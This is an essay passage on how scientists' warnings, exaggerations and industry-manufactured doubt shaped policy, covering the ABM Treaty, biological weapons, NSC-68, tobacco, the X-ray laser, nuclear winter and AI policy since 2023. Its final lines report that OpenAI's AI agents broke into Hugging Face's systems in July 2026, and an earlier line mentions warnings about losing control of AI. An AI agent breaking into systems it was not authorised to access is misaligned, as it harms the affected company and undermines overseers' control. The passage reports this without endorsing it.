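The scientists' dissent had some effect on the Senate. One senator said in the Congressional Record that "an impressive array of scientific skepticism" had persuaded him about Safeguard, though he may have had other reasons. In August an amendment to stop the system failed on a 50–50 tie, and the vice president added his vote against it. The scientists lost, but by a much smaller margin than critics of a weapons program usually did.

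By then physicists had also been talking to their Soviet counterparts for years, mostly through the Pugwash conferences, private meetings on nuclear dangers held since 1957. Von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* that in 1964 American scientists used such talks to argue against ABM systems and propose a treaty to limit them. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government. At the end of 1967 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, joined similar talks in Moscow. A year later Nixon chose him as national security adviser.

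Soviet leaders at first resisted limits on missile defense. When American officials urged such limits in June 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin replied that defending one's own people was moral. Five years later, his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors each.

Several participants credit the scientists. Soviet scientists wrote in 1983 that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that missile defenses would be futile and harmful, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers*. This testimony is useful because it comes from the side that changed its mind, but the Soviets were asking American scientists for help against President Ronald Reagan's new missile defense plan, so they had reason to flatter the Americans. Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash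 group, listed the ABM Treaty among the agreements that Pugwash had helped produce, as Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* reports.

*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study, is more cautious. It suggests that the talks may have made Soviet negotiators keener on broad limits but probably weren't necessary, because ordinary bargaining might have led to the same treaty. Safeguard's supporters argued that the Soviets agreed to limits because they feared the American system. Both explanations could be partly true, since a physicist's argument that defenses start an arms race is more convincing when the other side has begun to build them.

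The treaty also appealed to people who wanted different things. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) explains that the treaty's supporters managed to serve disarmament, stability and American advantage at once. The only American site became fully operational in 1975, and within days Congress voted to close it.

The treaty survived Reagan's "Star Wars" program of the 1980s, but the United States withdrew in 2002. By then the Soviet Union was gone, and American officials were more worried about small numbers of missiles from countries such as North Korea. The old arguments against missile defense were weaker for that threat. Kissinger, who had also changed sides, told the Senate in 1999 that having no defense encouraged others to acquire missiles, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The ABM Treaty and Missile Defense*. The treaty was durable, lasting thirty years, but it ended when leaders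 no longer believed the theory behind it. Arms control did not stop immediately after the withdrawal. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that the United States and Russia agreed on large cuts in warheads that same year.

### Meselson and biological weapons

In the summer of 1963, Meselson took a temporary job at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. His superiors assigned him to nuclear weapons in Europe, but he says he knew nothing about them, so he asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons center, he asked why the building in front of him made anthrax spores. His guide said that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

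Meselson argued that the best reason for the United States to give up biological weapons was their low cost. The United States was rich enough to afford nuclear weapons and most countries were not, so it had nothing to gain from showing the world how to make a cheap weapon that could destroy a city. A president could accept this argument without trusting the Soviet Union or caring about ethics, and Meselson seems to have believed it himself.

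For years Meselson made little progress. He wrote papers, talked to officials, and got to know the young staff members in congressional offices. He encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). He was friends with Kissinger, whose office was next to his laboratory. They ate lunch in the same kitchen, went through divorces at about the same time, and belonged to the same arms control seminar. Around the time Nixon took office, they ran into each other at the Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing," and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

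Other people were pushing in the same direction. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and Congress was asking questions. Documents from the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that Nixon's secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review of the programs in 1969. The armed services cared little about biological weapons, and Meselson recalls that Fort Detrick had great trouble getting any service to buy one.

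On November 25, 1969, Nixon renounced biological weapons entirely and promised never to use lethal chemical weapons first. Meselson wrote to him the next day, calling the decision "extraordinarily wise and courageous" (Meselson, 1969). So many factors influenced the decision that it's hard to say how much Meselson's papers contributed.

Meselson's influence is much clearer in a smaller decision a few months later. Nixon's announcement had not settled what to do about toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes make. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them all, the State Department wanted to ban them all, and Kissinger recommended banning only those that came from living organisms. Meselson had argued for a complete ban in a paper, *What Policy for Toxins?* One night in Florida, while Nixon was deciding, Kissinger phoned a friend he shared with Meselson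 to ask for a copy. A few hours later he called back to say that they had found the paper and that Nixon had chosen Meselson's position.

Most of Meselson's paper dealt with technical matters such as the weight of artillery shells. Kissinger later told him that only one section had mattered to Nixon, "The Authority and Credibility of the President." That section included a question from a newspaper editorial about how the president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism." Nixon also reportedly said that nobody cared about toxins.

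This is the closest any of the five cases comes to conclusive evidence, though it relies on Meselson's memory of what Kissinger told him. It is also an example of successful strategic framing. Meselson says he wouldn't normally have included a political argument, because he saw himself as a scientific and military adviser. But the argument was fair, and he didn't hide it from anyone else. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision* records that the paper appeared in the Congressional Record that February.

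Meselson said as little as he could in public. He worried that articles about the horrors of biological weapons would make people more interested in the weapons, so he mostly wrote for private circulation. His method was nearly the opposite of Pauling's, and it worked only because he could reach the people who would decide.

### The Soviet program

In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

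Meselson investigated the outbreak in the 1980s and thought the meat story was plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city, mapped where the victims had been, and showed that they had been downwind of the plant. He was willing to publish evidence against his earlier view, which is a good sign of candor. But the episode also shows that an adviser whom leaders trust can be wrong about something important, partly because advisers also rely on people they trust.

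Nixon's decision may still have been right. Meselson originally argued that the United States was better off without these weapons, whatever the Soviets did, because it wanted to discourage poorer countries from building them. American policy hasn't changed in more than 50 years. Meselson also repeats a former Soviet negotiator's argument that even an unverified treaty helps, because an official who proposes to break it has to explain what will happen if other countries find out, though that evidently wasn't enough to stop the Soviets.

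Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States pulled out of the talks in 2001. Meselson blames the drug industry's trade association, which assumed that companies would object. After the talks were over, he asked the head of the drug company Merck, who said that Merck would have welcomed inspectors.

### Experts, private contacts or protesters?

The political scientist Emanuel Adler gives the most credit to American experts. His article *The emergence of cooperation* appeared in the special issue on epistemic communities that Haas introduced in 1992. Because no two nuclear-armed sides had ever fought a nuclear war, leaders had no experience to learn from and depended on theories and models that American strategists and scientists developed in the 1950s and 1960s. The US government then chose some of these ideas as the basis for negotiations, and they spread to the Soviet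 Union. The ABM Treaty is his main example.

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista studied how private contacts with foreign scientists and doctors affected Soviet leaders from Khrushchev to Mikhail Gorbachev. He argues that access to the leader was hard to get in such a centralized system but very valuable, because a scientist who convinced the leader had convinced the government. Pugwash's Soviet members were well placed to get that access. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, says they came from an academy of sciences that was itself involved in military work.

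The historian Lawrence Wittner, in his three-volume *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, thinks both accounts leave out the main cause. He argues that governments rarely limited their nuclear weapons unless mass protest pressured them to, and he uses their own records to show how closely they watched public opinion.

These accounts conflict most over who started the process. Adler argues that the American government had to choose an idea before it could spread. Evangelista argues that scientists could influence Moscow even when Washington was hostile. In 1986, despite Washington's hostility, American seismologists set up equipment near a Soviet test site to show that a complete test ban could be verified. Wittner would say that neither government would have listened for long without street protests.

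The test ban fits Wittner's theory best, since fallout was a public issue before most leaders took it seriously. But protest can't explain the treaty's details, because many marchers wanted disarmament and the treaty moved the tests underground instead. The ABM Treaty fits Adler and Evangelista better, because few people marched for strategic stability. The toxin decision involved only a paper that Kissinger was anxious to find, with no crowds or foreign scientists.

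Conservatives have a fourth explanation for the end of the Cold War, that Reagan's toughness forced the Soviets to give in. Abrams (2001) calls this mythology in *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Evangelista's book. Abrams wasn't a neutral reviewer, because he had been a leader of one of the groups that Evangelista credits.

### What the successes had in common

| Proposal | Could scientists reach those who decided? | Was a workable plan ready? | Did the leaders already want it? | Result |
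|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the bomb first, 1945 | Hardly | Disputed | No | Failed |
| Civilian control, 1946 | Yes | Yes | Not at first | Adopted |
| International control, 1946 | In the US | Disputed | The Soviets didn't | Failed |
| Ban on all tests, 1958–63 | Yes | Disputed | Yes, with conditions | Failed |
| Ban on tests above ground, 1963 | Yes | Yes | The Soviets didn't at first | Adopted |
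| Stop Safeguard, 1969 | Yes | Yes | Nixon didn't | Failed by one vote |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes | The Soviets didn't at first | Adopted |
| Give up biological weapons, 1969 | Yes | Yes | Largely | Adopted |

Access to leaders seems to be necessary, but scientists also had it in several cases where they failed to persuade them. Years of trust helped Meselson and probably the Pugwash scientists, but such trust wasn't essential. The scientists of 1945 were strangers to Congress and still got much of what they wanted, because they were famous and the Senate could reject the president's bill.

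A ready plan may matter more. In every success, leaders had a plan they could adopt without first solving a hard technical or diplomatic problem. Even leaders who wanted a complete test ban didn't get one when experts and governments couldn't agree on how many inspections it would need.

Explaining a decision entirely by the leader's own wishes can be circular, because people often infer what a leader wanted from what he did. Better evidence comes from before the decision, such as Laird's request for a review or Eisenhower's offer in 1959. Truman and the Soviet leaders also changed their positions, so a leader who starts out opposed may still change his mind.

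The successes also required leaders to give up fairly little. The armed services didn't want biological weapons, underground tests could continue, and many experts doubted that missile defenses would work. In these cases, scientists never persuaded a leader to give up a weapon he considered vital.

Meselson and Franck both appealed to the leader's interests, but only Meselson succeeded. The biggest difference between them was that Kissinger went looking for Meselson's paper, whereas Stimson's aide sent Franck away. Meselson advises others to "Go to the top," though he admits that he might not have managed it without knowing Kissinger, and that even very distinguished people usually can't.

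## Have exaggeration, staged campaigns and manufactured doubt changed policy for long?

Meselson wrote accurate papers for a friend in the White House. Most people with a warning have no such friend, and some decide they need a more dramatic message. Companies that sell a dangerous product want to keep policymakers from acting on warnings.

In five American cases from the Cold War decades, people exaggerated, staged a message or manufactured doubt, and historians know a good deal about what those people privately thought. The tobacco industry had the most success, delaying strict regulation for decades. A strongly worded secret paper helped to shape defense policy from 1950 on, though a war shaped it more. Exaggerated claims about a weapon, a publicity campaign about how nuclear war would affect the climate, and a television film had much weaker effects, or effects that nobody can separate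 from those of other causes.

### The argument for it

People who defend engineered persuasion can accept that exaggerations are eventually exposed. Existing policies are hard to change, so a speaker may only need policymakers to believe her until the vote. If the law then lasts thirty years, it hardly matters that a historian exposes her in the twentieth. She may lose her reputation, but many people would find that acceptable if the danger was real and an honest warning would have failed.

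If this is right, policies that people win by exaggerating should often outlive the exaggeration.

### NSC-68 and the Korean War

In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, who directed the State Department's planning staff, led the drafting of the National Security Council's secret paper *NSC 68*. It described a struggle between freedom and slavery, with civilization at stake, and called for a rapid military buildup. It also reaffirmed the aims of a 1948 strategy paper, so it was mainly new in the size of the effort it proposed.

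Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later wrote that the purpose of NSC-68 was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. Cardwell (2011), in *NSC 68 and the Problem of Origins*, quotes his best-known admission, from 1969, that if the drafters made their points "clearer than truth", they were no different from most other educators.

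Nitze and Acheson sincerely feared the Soviet Union, and some of their errors were honest. In a lecture reprinted in *NSC-68* (Drew and Nitze, 1994), Nitze recalls relying on an intelligence estimate of 175 combat-ready Soviet divisions, only a third of which turned out to be at full strength. But two of the government's leading experts on the Soviet Union, George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, told Nitze at the time that his drafts overstated Moscow's ambition to expand. He changed some of the wording but never satisfied them.

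Nitze also left any cost figure out of NSC-68. He thought the United States needed to spend about $50 billion a year on security, when the defense budget was about $13 billion. In 1953 he explained that if the paper had included a number like that, "we never would have gotten the concurrences that we did get" (quoted in the chapter *NSC-68* of *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze).

Forty years later Nitze gave a more flattering reason, that Acheson wanted the government to choose a policy first and work out the cost separately. He also denied that the drafters had been writing for the public, although in the records of the drafting meetings, which Drew cites, he hopes for "a gospel which lends itself to preaching." The 1953 account is more believable, because it is earlier and makes him look worse.

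The drafters also controlled who saw the paper. Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson had promised Truman to keep spending down, so they showed him almost nothing until a meeting on March 22. He left in a rage within 15 minutes. They then collected signatures from the military chiefs and the three service secretaries under him. Johnson signed too, because refusing would have shown that he couldn't control his department.

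The paper reached Truman in April with all these signatures, and he asked what its proposals would cost. In early May he told reporters that the next defense budget would be smaller. On June 25 North Korea invaded South Korea. Truman approved NSC-68 at the end of September, and Acheson later remarked that "Korea saved us." The defense budget for that fiscal year rose to $48.2 billion according to Drew, or $58 billion according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

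Fordham (1997), in *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change*, argues that the war gets too much credit because Truman had informally accepted rearmament by the spring. A White House aide was already planning a presidential speech on it, and by late May the staff had dropped national health insurance and other expensive promises from their list of urgent bills. Fordham attributes the shift to a change in the people around Truman. At the State Department's request, Truman had agreed to move his budget director, who opposed higher military spending, to another job.

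Both sides can cite what Truman told budget officials on May 23. He asked them to keep questioning the program, which he said was not as large as some people seemed to think. He seems to have expected to spend more, but not four times as much. Before the invasion, the officials working on the costs were considering an increase of about $3 billion a year.

NSC-68 probably won Truman's consent to a modest increase in defense spending, and the Korean War led to most of the further increase. The paper still mattered after the war began in June, because it gave officials a ready plan for a worldwide buildup when they might otherwise have paid only for Korea. In Kingdon's terms, it was a solution already waiting when the policy window opened. A less dramatic paper with a cost estimate could have served the same purpose, if the same officials had signed it.

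The policy easily passes the ten-year test. Fordham noted in 1997 that American military spending, adjusted for inflation, had never returned to its pre-1950 level. Of the five cases, this one best supports the view that exaggeration can produce lasting policy. But Truman seems to have needed an actual invasion to believe the frightening parts.

### Tobacco

In December 1953, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met in New York and sought help from John Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that supporting science would work better than shunning it. They set up a research committee and publicized the views of scientists who doubted the link. In January 1954 they announced the committee in newspaper advertisements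 across the country and promised to cooperate with public health officials.

*Inventing conflicts of interest* (Brandt, 2012) describes how the program depended on giving academics financial ties to the industry. A politician who heard from a university professor that the question was still open might not know that the industry had paid for the professor's laboratory.

Historians know unusually well what the tobacco companies believed, because a leak in 1994 and lawsuits later in the decade released millions of their documents. In 1953 a chemist at R. J. Reynolds reviewed the research and took the evidence linking smoking to cancer seriously. In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. In 1969 an executive there summed up the strategy as "Doubt is our product."

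The tobacco companies didn't persuade everyone. In 1964 the US surgeon general reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and the next year Congress required a warning on cigarette packs. But the warning said only that smoking "may be hazardous", and the same law stopped states and federal agencies from requiring anything stronger for several years. Congress banned cigarette advertising from television and radio in 1970. It didn't let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes until 2009, 45 years after the surgeon general's report.

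Manufactured doubt was not the only cause of those years of delay. Tobacco farmers had powerful representatives in Congress, the companies gave money to campaigns, and tens of millions of voters smoked. The clearest measurement of the effect of manufactured doubt comes from a smaller decision. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that Philip Morris used tactics it called "sand in the gears" to delay a federal assessment of the risks of secondhand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992. Representative Thomas Bliley helped carry out the tactics.

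The companies also offered politicians ways to look active without imposing binding rules. *Harmful Marketing* describes a campaign that the industry launched in states considering limits on marketing to young people. It was presented as a way to help parents keep their children from smoking, but its purpose was to reassure political leaders that they didn't need such limits. In Britain, one company's 1989 strategy document shows that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements with governments didn't work. The companies promoted these agreements anyway to prevent binding rules and keep their access to ministers, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*.

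A 1998 settlement with 46 states dissolved three of the tobacco industry's research bodies (*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* lists them) and cost the companies more than $200 billion over 25 years, much of which they recovered by raising prices. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law by covering up the risks, and ordered them to publish corrections. Their appeals delayed the corrections until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

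By then, more than sixty years had passed since the meeting with Hill. The companies had lost their credibility, but that could not undo the cigarette sales they had made in the meantime.

### Teller and the X-ray laser

In September 1982 Teller, who had once promised Eisenhower bombs with almost no fallout, met Reagan to promote the X-ray laser. The idea came from the Livermore laboratory in California, which Teller had helped found. The laser was a nuclear bomb surrounded by thin rods. In the instant before the explosion destroyed them, the rods would turn some of its energy into X-ray beams that could hit distant missiles.

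In March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and his Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", followed. That December, after a promising underground test, Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser that the X-ray laser was entering its engineering phase, meaning that the basic science was done. A year later he wrote to Nitze, by then an arms control adviser, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a more advanced version. He said a single device the size of an executive desk might shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force.

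Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, knew the science was far from finished. He drafted letters to correct Teller's, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, wouldn't let him send them. Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985, and the dispute became public two years later. He didn't oppose the X-ray laser. His own division was developing it and stood to gain from Teller's promises, which makes his objections much more convincing.

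Teller overstated the evidence, but he probably believed what he wrote. He had been optimistic about weapons all his life, and nobody has produced a private note in which he doubted this one. The effect on policymakers who got his letters but not Woodruff's was much the same as if he had lied.

Physicists then found that part of the measuring equipment had made the beams look brighter than they were. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least ten more years of research to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work against missiles. The government ended the X-ray laser program in 1992 without having produced a weapon. The Strategic Defense Initiative lasted until 1993 and spent about $30 billion, mostly on other technologies.

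Teller's influence on Reagan's decision is uncertain. Reagan had disliked relying on the threat of retaliation for years, and his military chiefs had encouraged him to look at defenses a month before the speech. He also wanted a defense without nuclear weapons, and the X-ray laser needed a nuclear explosion to work. Teller's enthusiasm may have reassured him that a famous physicist thought the goal was possible.

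The laser program depended on Teller's claim and failed its tests, but missile defense remained a popular goal. After leaving the ABM Treaty, the United States put interceptors in Alaska in 2004, and in January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a national shield that would include interceptors in space. The Alaska interceptors hit incoming warheads directly and have nothing to do with Teller's laser, so they don't vindicate his claim.

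### Nuclear winter

On October 30, 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan published an article in *Parade*, a magazine that millions of Americans received with their Sunday newspaper. He warned that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block the sun for months, freeze the land in summer and perhaps lead to human extinction. Sagan and his colleagues presented the findings at a conference in Washington the next day, with help from the public relations firm Porter Novelli. Their paper appeared in *Science* on December 23.

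The order of events annoyed many scientists, though it was less reckless than it looks. About a hundred researchers had already examined the work at a private meeting that April. Sagan and his four coauthors, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, believed their results and stated many of the uncertainties in *Science*, in a paper most *Parade* readers never saw.

The weak point was the model, which treated the Earth as if it had no oceans to hold heat and no winds to spread the smoke unevenly. It gave land temperatures of −15°C to −25°C after a large war. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists who had used a three-dimensional model, reported in *Foreign Affairs* that the cooling would be much milder, more like autumn than winter. They still thought the cooling could ruin harvests and starve people far from the fighting.

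Lowering an estimate is a normal part of science, as it was for ozone. But Sagan had first presented the public with a worst case, so critics could describe the revision as the collapse of a hoax. Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist, complained in *Nature* in 1986 that the field lacked scientific integrity. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across South Asia. It didn't, and he later listed the warning among his mistakes.

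This is good evidence that other scientists trusted the field less. It is weaker evidence that policymakers did, because nobody surveyed them before and after, and many officials in the Reagan administration had never wanted to believe Sagan.

Lawrence Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), the fullest history of the episode, finds little direct effect on American policy. Congress asked questions, and the administration planned a research program. Sagan wanted governments to cut their arsenals below the level that could trigger the cooling. The Defense Department accepted that nuclear winter might be real but argued that its existing plans for a buildup were the best way to prevent it, since a stronger America would deter war.

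The claims about Reagan and Gorbachev rest mostly on their own words. In a February 1985 newspaper interview, Reagan mentioned nuclear winter and compared it to the cold summer that followed a huge volcanic eruption in the 1800s. Gorbachev told an interviewer in 2000 that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act.

Reagan's remark shows that the idea reached him. But he had already said in 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, so he didn't need Sagan to persuade him. Gorbachev's comment is more interesting, because Soviet scientists had run their own models and he trusted some of them. But he made it long after the event, and he also described the 1986 Chernobyl accident as a turning point in his thinking. Both statements are what Collier calls straws in the wind, evidence that is suggestive but not decisive.

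Later research has revived the theory. From 2007, Toon, Alan Robock and others published climate simulations in which even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cool the planet and damage harvests, although other modelers dispute how much smoke would rise high enough. Sagan may have been closer to the truth than his critics thought in 1986, which makes the damage to the field's reputation more unfortunate but wouldn't justify the certainty of the first announcement.

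### *The Day After*

Three weeks after Sagan's article, around 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Sagan appeared in the discussion that ABC broadcast afterward. The film dramatized an attack but didn't overstate its effects. It ended with a statement that a real attack would probably be worse.

Nicholas Meyer, the director, later said he had privately hoped the film would cost Reagan the 1984 election, but Reagan won 49 states. Polls before and after the broadcast found little change in Americans' views on defense policy.

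Reagan had watched a tape of the film at Camp David on October 10, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed." A diary entry from the same day is among the best evidence of how a president felt, and people often quote this one as proof that a film changed history.

They less often quote Reagan's conclusion that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war. He already believed this. In late November, days after the broadcast, new American nuclear missiles began arriving in West Germany on schedule.

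Reagan did start to speak more gently about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. It stayed in force for 31 years, until the United States withdrew in 2019. But other events could also explain the change. In the fall of 1983, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, a NATO exercise alarmed Moscow, and the Pentagon briefed Reagan on its plans for nuclear war. He wrote in his memoirs that the briefing reminded him of the film, so the film may have made the official plans feel real. Reagan also faced an election in 1984, and Gorbachev took over in 1985.

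Meyer has denied the popular story that Reagan sent him a telegram after the treaty to thank him for his part in it.

### Why blocking is easier

The tobacco companies wanted Congress not to act, and Congress doesn't act on most issues. Suppose a bill has to pass five separate points, such as a subcommittee and a vote in each chamber. With a 90% chance at each point, it has about a 59% chance of becoming law. If a campaign creates enough doubt to cut the chance at each point to 70%, the overall chance falls to about 17%. The campaign only has to make a few people at each point want to wait, even if it convinces no one that the product is safe.

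Someone who exaggerates to create a rule has to get the claim past all five points, and the claim then has to survive for as long as the rule needs defending. Agencies have to write regulations, companies sue, and each new budget lets opponents re-examine the evidence. If the exaggeration has a 10% chance of coming out each year, it has about a 65% chance of coming out within ten years. The X-ray laser, for example, failed the tests it needed to pass.

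Exposure also affects the two sides differently. A legislature can repeal a rule when it learns that the case for it was false, but it can't recover the years lost to a delay. The tobacco companies kept the profits from every year before the documents came out. The argument that a speaker need only be believed until the vote therefore fits a company that wants time much better than a scientist who wants a rule that officials will still enforce in twenty years.

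Blocking protective measures is also usually more profitable than pushing for them. Sponsoring and criticizing research is expensive, and the European Environment Agency points out that companies are more likely than public health groups to have the money for it. *The science of spin* (2021) lists other organizations, including asbestos companies, opioid manufacturers and the National Football League, that have used manufactured doubt to delay protective measures.

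These cases don't show that campaigns to block policy succeed because they are dishonest. Baumgartner's study of lobbying found that the status quo usually survives, whoever defends it. The biologists who opposed the recombinant DNA bills in 1977 blocked them with claims that were selective but mostly true. Manufactured doubt can also fail, as it did for the CFC industry once substitutes were in sight. Exaggeration can also work for people who want new policy. NSC-68 led to an expensive policy that lasted for decades, but it had two unusual advantages. It was secret until 1975, so critics couldn't read it, and the Korean War began before Truman had to decide how much of it he believed.

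### The exaggerations nobody found out about

A skeptic can object that these five cases are a biased sample. Historians know about the tobacco companies because someone leaked their documents and states sued them. Smith and McDaniel (2016), in *The Policy Dystopia Model*, note that these documents exposed many previously undetected industry activities. If one industry could hide so much for forty years, other people have surely exaggerated, won and never been caught.

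The objection is partly right. If ten of 40 exaggerated campaigns succeed and only four of those ten are ever exposed, a historian who studies the four will think that exaggeration always comes out, even though the other six successful campaigns were never exposed. An exaggerated warning is especially unlikely to be exposed if the danger turns out to be real, because people will remember the speaker as farsighted and are unlikely to check whether she had the evidence at the time.

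But the other 30 campaigns failed, and historians overlook most failures too. They can also miss candid advice that worked, since a quiet conversation that changed a minister's mind is unlikely to cause a scandal and may not appear in the files. These missing cases could make exaggeration look either worse or better than it is.

Some exaggerations should also leave evidence even if nobody confesses. If a law rests on a claim that later research contradicts, investigators can find the contradiction without knowing what the speaker privately thought. They could take every warning a legislature heard in a given year, including the forgotten ones, and compare each with what scientists knew then and later. Without the speakers' private notes, they would miss exaggerations that later research happened to support.

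## What has moved politicians on AI since 2023?

Failed warnings about AI are still on record, along with the dates when politicians heard them and what those politicians said next, whereas most failed warnings from the Cold War are hard to find. The politicians' private notes are not available, so their public positions are much easier to trace than their beliefs.

Between 2023 and the summer of 2026, American politicians heard many warnings about AI, and Congress passed no law on the most advanced systems. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, two months after a serious incident at its rival OpenAI. Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for action. By early December Congress still hadn't passed anything, though three states had.

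### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares a survey of 524 local officials from 2022 with one of 504 from 2023. Most officials supported government oversight of AI, and many felt poorly prepared to make decisions about it. Democrats supported regulation more than Republicans did, but Republicans moved toward majority support between the two surveys.

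The surveys can't show why the Republicans' views changed, because ChatGPT, heavy news coverage and several public warnings all came within months of each other. They are still a useful baseline, since they show that regulating AI already appealed to many officials before most of them had heard anyone say AI might cause human extinction.

The idea that AI could cause human extinction was so unfamiliar in Congress that one senator misunderstood it. At a hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, read out an old remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal thought Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

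### A statement, a summit and a Senate forum

Two weeks later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Altman, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology.

The clearest response came from Britain. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that he would host an international summit on AI safety. He quoted the statement in a speech that October, but added that extinction was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now." The statement gave him something respectable to quote, but he was probably already paying attention to the risk. He had met the heads of the three companies six days before the statement appeared, and the official account of that meeting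 mentioned existential threats.

At the summit in November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they adopted no binding rules. Britain also founded an institute to test AI models. The institute has survived one change of government and now has a slightly different name.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order days before the summit that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. Like Reagan's diary entry about *The Day After*, this is only weak evidence that the film influenced policy, because Biden's staff had been working on AI policy for months.

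Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organized a series of closed forums on AI. On December 6, 2023, senators heard opposing views of its largest risks. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for two decades, told them that people could lose control of it. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, disputed such fears. A senator with no technical background had little basis for choosing between them, since no AI system had yet escaped human control.

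Schumer's bipartisan group published its recommendations in 2024, including at least $32 billion for AI development and safeguards. Congress has done little to follow up, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) describes similar inaction on other proposals, including a 2024 House task force report that leaders of both parties greeted "with a shrug."

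### Setbacks in Washington, laws in the states

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025. At an international summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety." In May the House voted to block states from regulating AI for ten years.

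The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump tried again to stop such laws by ordering the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

The states kept legislating. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate AI. They recommended requiring developers to disclose more, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a law along those lines. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, supports the states' emphasis on transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

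Under SB 53, large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California and New York passed their laws before the events of 2026, so those events can't explain them. In California, the governor rejected one rule, consulted experts and then accepted a milder one, which looks more like Weiss's enlightenment or the Asilomar guidelines. The European Commission proposed its AI Act even earlier, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

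### The incident in July

Discussion continued in Washington, including at a House roundtable in April 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

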